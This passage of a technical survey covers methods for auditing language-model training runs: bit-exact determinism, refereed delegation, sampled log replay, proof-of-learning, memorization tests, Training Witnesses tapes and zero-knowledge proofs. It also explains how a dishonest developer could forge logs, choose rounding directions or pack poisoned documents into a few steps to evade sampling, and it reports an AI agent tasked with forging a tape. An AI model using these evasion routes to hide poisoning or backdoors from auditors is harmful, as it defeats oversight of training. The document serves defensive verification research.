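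In large models, communication between GPUs is another source of differences. Each GPU holds partial sums, and changing the number of GPUs changes where the sums are split. Rhyner and colleagues note that the communication software also chooses the order of addition based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. In ordinary software, the number of GPUs also affects which documents go into which batch, which makes a much larger difference than rounding. Some ways of dividing a model across GPUs don't change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from Mistral Small 3 on one, two or four GPUs when each GPU computed whole layers, because no sum was then split between GPUs.

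### Forcing the same bits

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses rounding to remove most of the differences between chips' results. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This fails when two chips' results fall on opposite sides of the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if the chips compute to six decimal places and round to two, 0.124999 becomes 0.12 and 0.125001 becomes 0.13, and the runs diverge.

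The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. For values far from a boundary, the auditor ignores the log and rounds normally, because copying the direction could create a mismatch. For example, if the trainer had 0.120001 and rounded down to 0.12, an auditor with 0.119999 who also rounded down would get 0.11.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The main burden is the log, which for GPT-2 takes about 20 megabytes per step after compression and would be 20 terabytes over a million steps. The auditor needs fewer than one in ten million of its entries.

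The log also lets a dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use choose the rounding direction for values that fall near a boundary on both chips. With n such values, the trainer can pick among up to 2ⁿ models that would all pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that all of these models still come from the declared data, and that these models differ from each other much less than models trained on the same data in a different order. This makes a planted backdoor unlikely, but the researchers leave open what an adversary could achieve by choosing the directions carefully.

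*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by fixing the order of addition in its software library, RepOps. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute thousands of these sums at the same time, in any order, as long as it adds the terms within each sum one after another. The slowdown is moderate for large matrices and high for small ones, which leave much of the GPU idle. In 2025 the library worked only for 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

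Fixing the order of additions in attention makes processors wait for each other. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, lowered throughput by up to 37.9%. Their program DASH keeps the order fixed but schedules the work better. With four processors and four blocks of work, processor 0 takes the blocks in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, processor 1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on, so no two processors add to the same total at once. This makes the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the earlier deterministic version. DASH makes runs repeatable on one kind of GPU, which helps a developer find bugs but does not help an auditor who has different hardware.

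Training Open-1B required doing arithmetic operations in the same order on any hardware and across 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to match the behavior of the least capable machine. For example, Apple's GPUs replace tiny numbers with zero, so NVIDIA GPUs do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. They defined the data as one long stream before dividing it among GPUs. They also fixed the order in which machines combine their results. With six machines, this took 3.5 times as long as the standard method.

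Most of the training arithmetic in Open-1B uses 8-bit integers, because integer addition has no rounding and so gives the same sum in any order. Reproducible code for 16-bit floating-point numbers reached only 3.3% of the GPUs' theoretical speed, compared with 40.5% for optimised ordinary code. Even with integers, training was several times slower than usual, so the team used only a tenth of the data used to train the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B averages 61.5.

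Rhyner and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to get exact sums with 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to save memory and time. In this format, groups of 32 numbers share a scale, and each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times that scale. In units of half the scale, these are whole numbers from −12 to 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144 in size. A 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). If all groups have the same scale, the GPU can therefore add more than 116,000 products in any order without rounding.

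Numbers of different scales need a finer common unit, which makes the whole numbers larger. CertiSum, a program by Rhyner and colleagues, computes an upper limit for each sum. If the limit is below 2²⁴, it keeps the GPU's fast result, and otherwise it recalculates the sum exactly. On educational web text, 99.2% of the sums in matrix products needed no more than 24 binary digits. For attention and for most calculations of how the weights should change, the quick check rarely succeeds, so CertiSum goes straight to the exact method, which accounts for much of its overhead. It gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B. The weights also matched when the team changed the number of GPUs and the division of the model among them every 40 steps.

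Badash and colleagues imitate the GPU on an ordinary processor, without changing the trainer's software. To learn a GPU's hidden order of addition, they give it sums in which a few huge terms cancel out and the remaining terms are tiny. If the tiny terms show up in the result, the chip must have added the huge ones to each other first. Their simulator, Hawkeye, matched every result in tests on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, with matrices of up to 4,096 rows and columns. It covers only matrix multiplication, so an auditor would still need matching versions of the other operations.

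| Source | Where results match bit for bit | Measured cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | Repeated runs on one kind of GPU | Up to 37.9% lower attention throughput before their improvement |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three kinds of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the log |
| Arun and colleagues | Single NVIDIA GPUs of different kinds | For a model with about a billion weights, 1.7 times the time on an A100 and 4.7 times on a T4 |
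| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, clusters of any size | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, several ways of sharing the model | 1.12 to 1.61 times the time with larger inputs |
| Badash and colleagues | NVIDIA matrix multiplication, repeated on an ordinary processor | None |

Donaghy and colleagues measured Open-1B against highly optimised 16-bit training, while Rhyner and colleagues measured CertiSum against their own 4-bit software without the exact sums. With larger inputs, it was about as fast as ordinary 16-bit training or up to 1.24 times faster. But Rhyner and colleagues used at most four GPUs at a time and trained for only 200 steps. Nobody has yet shown that the overhead stays low in a run as long as Open-1B's, let alone in one of the largest runs.

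Developers often finish a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and then trains on the scores they receive, so an auditor has to reproduce the answers as well as the training steps. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that software for repeatable text generation at first reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version reduced the loss to about 34%. The same developers then made a complete reinforcement-learning run repeatable.

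### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts any result that is close enough, so developers can keep their usual software. It sets two limits on the error in each operation. The theoretical limit is the worst case that the rules of rounding allow. The measured limit is based on how far apart the results were when Yao and colleagues ran each operation on four kinds of NVIDIA GPU. For language models, the measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. The settings that TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B by about 0.3%.

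To test the limits, the team shifted a model's intermediate results as far as each limit allowed, trying to change its output. Up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the theoretical limits, and none succeeded under the measured ones. But a committee vote settles disputes under the measured limits, so a majority of the committee must be honest.

These experiments concern single answers from finished models, and Yao and colleagues only sketch how to extend TAO to training, where tolerated errors could add up. Suppose each step may deviate by one part in a million. Over a million steps, ordinary rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total deviation of about one part in a thousand. A developer who pushed in the same direction at every step could accumulate a change as large as the weights themselves. Later steps might undo some of that, but a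 limit on each step does not guarantee it. The same worry applies to *OVIG* (2026), which checks training by comparing the calculated changes to the weights and allows for ordinary numerical variation. Exact matching allows no deviation, which is the main argument for using it despite the extra work it requires.

### Finding the disputed operation

An auditor who gets a different hash has shown only that two parties disagree. The auditor may have made a mistake, or may be lying, and a court cannot repeat the run to find out. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum devised a procedure for such cases called refereed delegation, which needs only a referee with a small computer. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe it for computer programs in general, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to training. For a run of 1,000,000 steps it works like this:

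1. Both parties carry out the declared procedure, and each sends the referee a hash of its final checkpoint, including the optimizer state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, the referee knows that the parties agree at step 0 and disagree at step 1,000,000. It asks both for the hash at step 500,000. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run, and otherwise the referee continues with the first half.
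3. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch. After 20 rounds it contains a single step, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.
4. A step might consist of 10,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications. The parties hash the result after each one, and 14 more rounds isolate a single operation, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.
5. The referee obtains the inputs of that operation, checks them against the hash on which both parties agree, and does the calculation itself. Whoever claimed a different output loses.

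Each of the 34 rounds requires two 32-byte hashes, so all the rounds together take about two kilobytes. The inputs of the last operation are larger. Arun and colleagues estimate that even the biggest operation in a language model can be split into pieces that each need dozens of megabytes of memory, which a laptop can handle.

A dishonest party gains nothing by sending false hashes. At every round the referee keeps a stretch of the computation that starts where the parties agree and ends where they disagree. When only one operation is left, the two parties have claimed different outputs from the same input. At most one output can be right, and an honest party always has the right one. This argument depends on bit-exact determinism. If rounding differed between their machines, two honest parties could disagree after the first step, and the referee would rule against one of them.

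The parties might also disagree about what the last operation was or what its inputs were. In Verde, each party sends a description of the operation and hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the operations differ, the referee compares them with the declared model. If the inputs differ, the referee asks for a Merkle path showing that the input belongs to the agreed starting checkpoint, or checks the input against an earlier operation that both parties accept. The referee runs the operation itself only if the parties agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its outputs.

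In practice, the parties do not hash the weights after every step. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds to hash a model with eight billion weights and its optimizer state, so a million hashes would take 174 days. The parties save a limited number of checkpoints during the run and recompute the disputed stretch later. If they saved only the start, halving could force each of them to recompute ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of the run, which is nearly all of it again. Verde instead divides each disputed stretch into N parts, so that the share to recompute is

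1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With N = 20 this is about 5%, and the saved weights of the eight-billion-weight model fill a few hundred gigabytes. With N = 100 it is about 1%, but the saved weights fill a few terabytes. Three rounds are then enough to find one step among a million, because 100³ is a million.

### Who has to be honest, and who pays

The procedure protects the public if at least one party is honest, whereas a simple vote needs an honest majority. If every party is dishonest and they all report the same false result, the referee sees no dispute. If their false results differ, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts it. Two companies that rent the same data centre, or that both gain from a false claim, are therefore poor checks on each other.

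A dishonest developer could also try to exhaust the honest party by entering many false claims under invented names. In the original procedure, the honest party might have to defeat 1,000 such claims one after another. Nehab and Teixeira organise the disputes as a tournament instead. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, so 1,000 claims need only about 10 rounds.

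The honest party must still carry out the whole run before it can know that something is wrong, which at least doubles the total cost of computing. A verifier can save money by replaying only selected stretches, as *ReplayAudit* (2026) does for fine-tuning, but it may then miss the false step. Someone needs a reason to pay for the checking. Yao and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be to deter cheating. If cheating saves a provider an amount s and the chance of detection is d, the penalty must exceed s/d, leaving aside false accusations. If a provider saves 90% of its costs and faces a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 18 times the cost of the honest work, or about $1.4 billion for a $77 million training run. This assumes that the provider cheats to save computing. A developer who wants to tilt a model's opinions saves nothing by cheating, and its gain is much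 harder to estimate.

Challengers who are paid only a share of the penalties earn nothing when developers are honest, so they may stop checking. Yao and colleagues add random audits by a committee and pay its members from users' fees whenever the result proves correct.

Besides money, the challenger needs the starting weights and all the data. In the ratings example, it would see what each of the 10,000 people answered. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's weights are secret, their method works only with auditors the trainer is willing to show the weights to. The trainer can then choose who gets to challenge it, and it has little reason to choose an auditor who would dispute its claims.

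## Training logs checked by sampling

A verifier that cannot repeat a whole training run can repeat parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data went into each step. The verifier then loads one checkpoint, carries out the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. It needs only the data for the steps it repeats, so the developer may be able to keep the rest private. Checking only some steps gives less certainty than repeating the whole run, and the loss can be calculated.

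### How many false steps a sample catches

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, decides separately for each step, and recognises every false step that it replays. One false step then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the run contains k false steps, the probability that all of them escape is

(1 − p) × (1 − p) × … × (1 − p) = (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps in the run | All escape if the verifier replays 1% of steps | All escape if it replays 10% |
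|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 460 | 1% | practically never |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 460 false ones are less than 0.05% of the total, yet a verifier that replays 1% of the run will almost certainly find at least one of them. Short runs are much harder to check this way. Training on the 10,000 ratings takes 100 steps, so a 1% sample averages one step, and a developer who faked the entire stage would go undetected 37% of the time. To have a 99% chance of catching ten false steps among the hundred, the verifier would have to replay about 37 of them, so it might as well repeat the whole stage.

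If a share s of the run is fake and the verifier replays n randomly chosen stretches, the run passes with probability at most (1 − s)ⁿ. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on three kinds of small model, each with at most about 500,000 weights. The simulated cheat stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with copies of its last genuine checkpoint. The verifier replayed ten stretches of 50 steps. When 10% of the run was fake, the limit was 35%, and between 31% and 49% of cheats passed, depending on the model. With 30% fake, the limit was 3% and the measured rates were 2% to 4%. When half the run was fake, no cheat passed.

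The 49% came mostly from unlucky draws. In one of the passes, however, the verifier did draw a partly fake stretch, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the error stayed within the margin allowed for hardware noise. The formula assumes that replaying a false stretch always exposes it, which may not hold if the margin is loose.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect faked runs without replaying any training, using statistics that the trainer reports at each step, such as the size of the update. This failed when a dishonest trainer copied plausible statistics from the genuine part of its own run. Given one faked run and one honest run, the detectors picked out the faked one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

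The verifier must draw its sample only after the developer has committed to the whole log. If it announces the draws one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, a developer who has seen the last draw can fake the rest of the log without risk. The verifier must also check that each stretch starts from the weights at which the previous one ended, and that the last stretch ends at the released model. Without this check, the developer could log one run and release the model from another. The check only requires comparing hashes.

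### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, gave this kind of log its name. Their log contains the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings in force at each step. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and has it timestamped, which prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published it first. The verifier proceeds as follows:

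1. It checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares the numbers in each layer with the distribution that the developer declared. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest movements in every epoch.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of these movements, repeats the recorded steps and measures the distance between its own result and the next checkpoint in the log.
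4. It accepts the log if every distance is below a tolerance δ.

Honest training mostly changes the weights by small amounts, so Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes, where they expected a shortcut's errors to be easiest to see.

To find out how much tolerance honest developers need, they trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, for 200 epochs of 390 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same batches. They expressed the distance between the two results as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, repeating a single step gave a distance of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so the second model was almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would have been. The software's settings for repeatable arithmetic reduced this to 0.569, but they took more computing time, lowered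 accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help ResNet-50. Without bit-exact determinism, the verifier therefore has to check training in short stretches. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers do anyway, kept the distance well below that of the whole run.

A verifier that replays only a few steps per epoch can still see most of the training data over many epochs. If it replays ten of the 390 steps in each epoch, any given image has a 2.6% chance of being in that epoch's sample. Over 200 epochs, the chance that the image is sampled at least once is 1 − (1 − 10/390)²⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, so a 1% sample of their training steps reveals about 1% of the data.

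Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers showed that a cheat can construct logs that pass the check with less work than honest training takes.

The tolerance is a weak point in any such scheme because a single distance between two lists of several billion weights can stay small even if a few of the weights are badly wrong. *OVIG* therefore compares gradients, which are the changes to the weights computed from a batch of data. After replaying a stretch of training, the verifier computes the gradient at its own weights and at the developer's, and sorts the differences by size. Separate limits apply to the smallest, middle and largest differences. These limits come from honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

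In tests on language and image models, these limits wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training, although the rate reached 1.1% when the researchers reused limits from a different dataset. The researchers also used the limits to design an attack that stayed within them while trying to change particular answers of the model. It never succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. When the check instead used a tolerance on the distance between weights, some attacks succeeded even with a checkpoint at every step. Checking added a 14.3% overhead to training. The scheme relies on a committee with an honest majority to carry out the replays, and does not cover attacks on the optimizer state.

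### The same update from different data

A log that passes every check may still list the wrong data. In the simple model whose one weight is the approval rate, any two batches of 100 ratings with 62 approvals each shift the weight by the same amount. A developer could replace one rater's approval in the log with someone else's, and the verifier would compute the same weight to the last bit.

Real models have far more weights, so exact coincidences are rare. But a training step averages over a batch, and two quite different batches can have nearly the same average effect. Thudi, Jia and colleagues named this property forgeability in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) says that one dataset forges another if its batches can replace the other's and still reproduce every logged step to within a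 small error ε.

Thudi and colleagues considered what a company could do when people ask it to remove their data from a model. Instead of retraining, the company could search for batches that leave out those people's data but produce almost the same updates, and write these batches into the log without changing the model. The researchers found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, and concluded that neither the final weights nor the intermediate checkpoints can establish which data a developer used. A successful replay shows only that the recorded data could have produced the recorded step.

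*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point: a model's owner can hand over a complete history of updates that appears to prove it never used somebody's data when it did. The paper concludes that researchers should focus less on whose data went into a model and more on what the model produces. Controlling outputs may satisfy someone who fears that a model will repeat their private messages, but it does not help a rater who wants to know whether the developer counted her rating.

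How much room a forger has depends on the tolerance. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how large the set of possible substitutes for one data point is when the substitute's gradient may differ from the original by at most ε. For smooth models in general, the size of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r counts the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the set ten billion times smaller. Data drawn at random will practically never fall into it, so a forger has to construct unusual data, and an auditor who examines the supposed batches may notice that they look odd. Dixit and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found forging hard in practice. In one, rounding errors grew over the course of training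 until an exact forgery was unrealistic. In the other, the substitute batches left larger errors than ordinary hardware noise does.

These results are a good reason to make tolerances tight, but they leave some doubt about language models. The calculation treats data as continuous, like the brightness of a pixel, while text consists of separate words. And a forger searches for data rather than drawing it at random.

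In all of this work, the forger makes the substitution after training, when they already know the updates they have to imitate. A developer who must commit to the data and their order before the first training step can't do this.

### A seed made from the data, and a test of recent memory

Choi and colleagues tie the order of the data to the data themselves. The developer hashes every document and then computes the seed as

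s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

where r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed and an unrelated order. If the developer later names a false dataset, the order that follows from it will not fit the checkpoints. The developer also has to settle on every document before it can know what the weights will be when that document's turn comes, which makes it very hard to design documents for a particular effect on the weights.

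The developer can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds by varying r, so the scheme ties the seed to the data but does not prevent the developer from picking a favorable one. Replacing r with a value from a public randomness beacon would prevent this and still tie the seed to the data.

To check that a checkpoint fits the declared order, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it for a document d and weights W as

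M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

The unseen documents are the last ones in the order the seed produces, and the developer must leave them out of training. If the log is accurate, M for a given stretch of data jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that stretch, then declines. The verifier can look for this pattern by running the model on a sample of the documents, without any training.

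They trained the language model GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average the advantage peaked where it should have according to the log. The same pattern appeared in the published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to about a billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. When they sampled 1% of the documents, the tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

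The test is good at detecting documents that the developer declared but skipped. The verifier can measure how much M rose for each document at a given checkpoint, then set a threshold that 10% of the unseen documents fall below. Skipped documents behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of the declared documents do, at most a fifth of them can have been skipped. In experiments where the developer skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of one stretch, this estimate reliably distinguished stretches with no omissions from those with even small ones. The test also exposed a log that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data before the join.

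The memory test cannot detect added data, because the verifier does not know which extra documents to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memory test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than usual in that stretch. The verifier therefore knew which stretch to repeat, and repeating it revealed the discrepancy. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would not stand out in this way. The researchers say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, either of which may need only a little data.

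The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The seed has to come from data that already exist, so a developer who collects ratings in rounds needs a new seed for each round. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

In *Training Witnesses*, the checking happens on the developer's own computers. A small program runs alongside the training, records every step, and immediately repeats a random 1% of the steps. The verifier receives only the record, which Liu and Sharma call a tape, and never repeats any training. How far the verifier can trust the record therefore depends on how hard it is for the developer to tamper with the program.

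The tape begins with a root entry. It contains a number that the verifier uses only once, hashes of the starting weights and of the function f that performs one training step, and the first of a series of public keys. A second entry contains hashes of the recording program and of the code around it. Then comes an entry for each step, which the program builds in this order:

1. Before the step, it records a short fingerprint of the weights, another of the optimizer state, and a hash of the batch.
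2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes everything so far, together with secret material that the developer cannot see, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it must check the step.
4. To check a step, it restores the earlier state, runs f on the recorded batch, and compares the outcome with what it recorded. It also compares one weight, picked at random, and writes both values into the tape.

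The developer has to hand over a step's result before anyone can compute the number that determines whether the program will check that step, so it cannot choose to cheat only on unchecked steps. Changing the result afterwards would change the number too.

Each entry also includes a signature and a hash of the previous entry. The program uses each signing key only once and derives the next key from it. Removing, altering or inserting an entry breaks the chain from that point on.

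The function f must also be small, because a developer could otherwise hide a whole dataset inside the training code and declare a harmless batch. The program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch, for a fixed L. Someone who has a passage can hash it the same way and look for a match to check whether the developer declared it as training data. A small edit to a long document leaves most of these hashes unchanged.

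### A fingerprint that resists small changes

*Training Witnesses* multiplies each weight matrix by a narrower matrix Q and hashes the result, because saving a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow. The columns of Q are random, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Q stays the same throughout the run, and the verifier can later apply it to the released model.

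Suppose one row of a matrix has three weights a, b and c, and Q has a single column with the entries 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48. The fingerprint of the row is

0.6a + 0.64b + 0.48c

Changing any one weight changes this number. To hide a change, a developer has to alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by raising a by 0.64 and lowering b by 0.6. With two columns, the effects must cancel in two numbers at once, which takes at least three weights. In general, for practically every random Q with l columns, a change to a row that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights. Because a hidden change must be spread over several weights, comparing one random weight has a somewhat better chance of finding it.

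The optimizer state has a different fingerprint, computed in several rounds with fresh random numbers. Each round misses a difference with probability at most one half, so the chance that all 20 of 20 rounds miss it is less than one in a million.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the completeness theorem, the verifier accepts every honest tape. The fingerprints depend only on the weights, the state and the declared random numbers, so the fingerprint taken after one step always matches the one taken before the next step, and every replay agrees with the record. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, the replay runs on the same machine as the original step, which avoids the differences between chips that made Open-1B so slow to train.

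The soundness theorem has two parts. If the tape contains at least k false steps, the verifier accepts it with probability at most ε̄ᵏ, where ε̄ is the highest probability that a single false step goes undetected. If all steps are genuine but the released weights never occurred in the run, the verifier accepts only if the developer has found two different checkpoints with the same hash, which is infeasible.

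It would be natural to read ε̄ as 1 − p, which would make the first part the same as the sampling formula. For most forms of cheating that is right. A false optimizer state, or a change to the weights that alters their fingerprint, comes to light whenever the program replays the step. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact is another matter, because then only the one randomly picked weight can expose it. If such a change affects g of the model's N weights, the proved limit on its chance of escape is

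1 − p × g/N

apart from a negligible term for broken hashes. Suppose Q has 10 columns and the model has two billion weights. The smallest hidden change affects 11 weights, and a replay would expose it with a probability of about 5.5 in a billion. Even 460 such steps would almost certainly escape. Against a developer who can hide every change from the fingerprint, the theorem promises next to nothing.

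Ordinary training on undeclared text changes weights throughout the model and would hardly ever leave the fingerprint intact, but it is an open question whether someone could preserve the fingerprint on purpose. Liu and Sharma tried to do so with a finished model of 100 million weights. They trained it to change its predictions on a chosen set of texts and keep them the same elsewhere, while moving the weights only in directions that should not affect the fingerprint. Because of rounding, the fingerprint still changed detectably in every altered model they report. Restricting the weight changes this way also made it harder to alter the chosen predictions without damaging the others. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one method of attack on one small model.

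### Detection rates and costs

In further experiments the developer secretly substituted, added or removed training sequences while the program checked 1% of the steps. The measured detection rates matched the theory almost exactly, and detection was nearly certain at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. For comparison, Liu and Sharma ran Choi and colleagues' memory test, which missed most of the additions.

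But the simulated developer spread its changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for sampling to catch. The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not the number of false documents. If a developer adds 4,600 undeclared documents by putting ten in each of 460 steps, it escapes detection 1% of the time. If it packs them into five steps of 920, it escapes 95% of the time. Packing them so tightly might make them less effective, but a small, roughly constant number of poisoned documents may be enough even for a large model.

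The checks add little overhead. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory on the graphics processors. Copying the optimizer state to ordinary memory while the processors are already waiting for each other avoids much of the overhead. The verifier can check the tape as it arrives, using a small, constant amount of memory. These tests used at most two graphics processors, so the overhead on a cluster of thousands is unknown.

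A developer could also keep trying until the sampled checks happen to miss every false step. With 460 false steps, this would take about 100 attempts on average, which is a lot of computation for a large model but not for a short finishing stage. The theorem therefore assumes that the verifier registers one attempt for each single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a rejection.

### Trusting the program on the developer's machine

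The soundness proof assumes that the recording program reports accurately even though it runs on a computer that the developer controls. In the theory, Liu and Sharma ensure this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a program correctly. This would be too slow for every step, so the working system uses an obfuscated program instead. Its signing keys and logic are scrambled together so that someone with the whole file should still be unable to extract the keys, copy the code or change what it does. The working system therefore relies on an unproven engineering assumption that the developer cannot do any of this.

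The technique, white-box cryptography, has a poor record. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the best-known early design in 2002, and other cryptographers broke it two years later. In *Training Witnesses*, the recording program also has to share a running Python process with the developer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection of that process as best-effort. They tested the program by telling an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a valid but false tape, and stopped after eight hours without success. They did not commission a professional security audit. A company with a licence or a lawsuit at stake could spend months trying to do the same. Until someone has made a serious attempt, the tape is a better safeguard against careless or moderately dishonest developers than against determined ones.

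Liu and Sharma's other large assumption is that the developer cannot hide much undeclared information in the starting weights without the verifier, who has a copy of them, noticing. Nobody has a reliable way to tell from a set of weights what data they were trained on. This does not matter if the run starts from random numbers generated from an agreed seed. But in the ratings example, the 100 steps start from a model that has already been trained on billions of documents, so the developer would need a tape for that earlier stage too, as Jia and colleagues require a log for every earlier model back to a random start.

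## Zero-knowledge proofs that the training steps were computed correctly

A verifier who samples training steps can miss a few false ones, and a recording program on the developer's computer is only as reliable as its protection against tampering by the developer. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems because it covers every step and its soundness does not depend on who controls the computer. The verifier can also check it without seeing the data or the weights. The obstacle is that, for a language model, proving a training step takes the developer something like a thousand times as long as carrying it out.

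### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems work on arithmetic constraints, which are equations that all hold only if every calculation was right. Take a model with one weight w that predicts a rating y from a single number x. A training step with step size η consists of four calculations, and each gives one equation:

a = w × x

e = a − y

g = e × x

w′ = w − η × g

With w = 3, x = 2, y = 5 and η = 1, the prediction a is 6, the error e is 1, the shift g is 2 and the new weight w′ is 1. If the developer claims that w′ is 2, no choice of a, e and g makes all four equations true. In cryptography, the witness is the set of secret values that satisfy the equations, including the intermediate results.

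Real models need vastly more equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put a single forward pass of a model with seven billion weights over 2,048 tokens at around ten trillion multiplications, and a training step needs a backward pass as well. Since the verifier cannot check these one by one, the proof works as follows:

1. The developer runs the step and records the witness.
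2. It commits to the witness, so it can no longer change any value.
3. The verifier names some random numbers.
4. The developer proves that the equations hold in a combination that depends on those numbers. For example, it can multiply the error in each equation by a different random number and show that the total is zero. If even one equation is false, the total is zero only by a rare coincidence.

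In most systems the developer obtains the "random" numbers by hashing its own commitments, so it doesn't need to exchange messages with a verifier. Because anyone can recompute the hash, the proof becomes a file that the public can check. A dishonest developer could keep changing its commitments until the hash came out in its favour, so the chance of success on each attempt must be small enough that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail. To keep the witness secret, the developer mixes extra random values into everything it reveals.

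### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix products. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap way to check one in the 1970s. To test the claim AB = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

where the semicolon separates the rows. If r is (2, 3), then Br is (28, 38) and A(Br) is (104, 236). Cr is also (104, 236), so the check passes. Had the developer put 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

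The false matrix would pass if the second number in r were 0. In general, let d be the list of errors in a row where C is wrong. The check misses these errors only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … = 0. Suppose d₂ is not zero. Then, whatever the other numbers in r are, exactly one value of r₂ makes the sum zero. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2²⁵⁵, the chance of drawing that value is about 1 in 2²⁵⁵.

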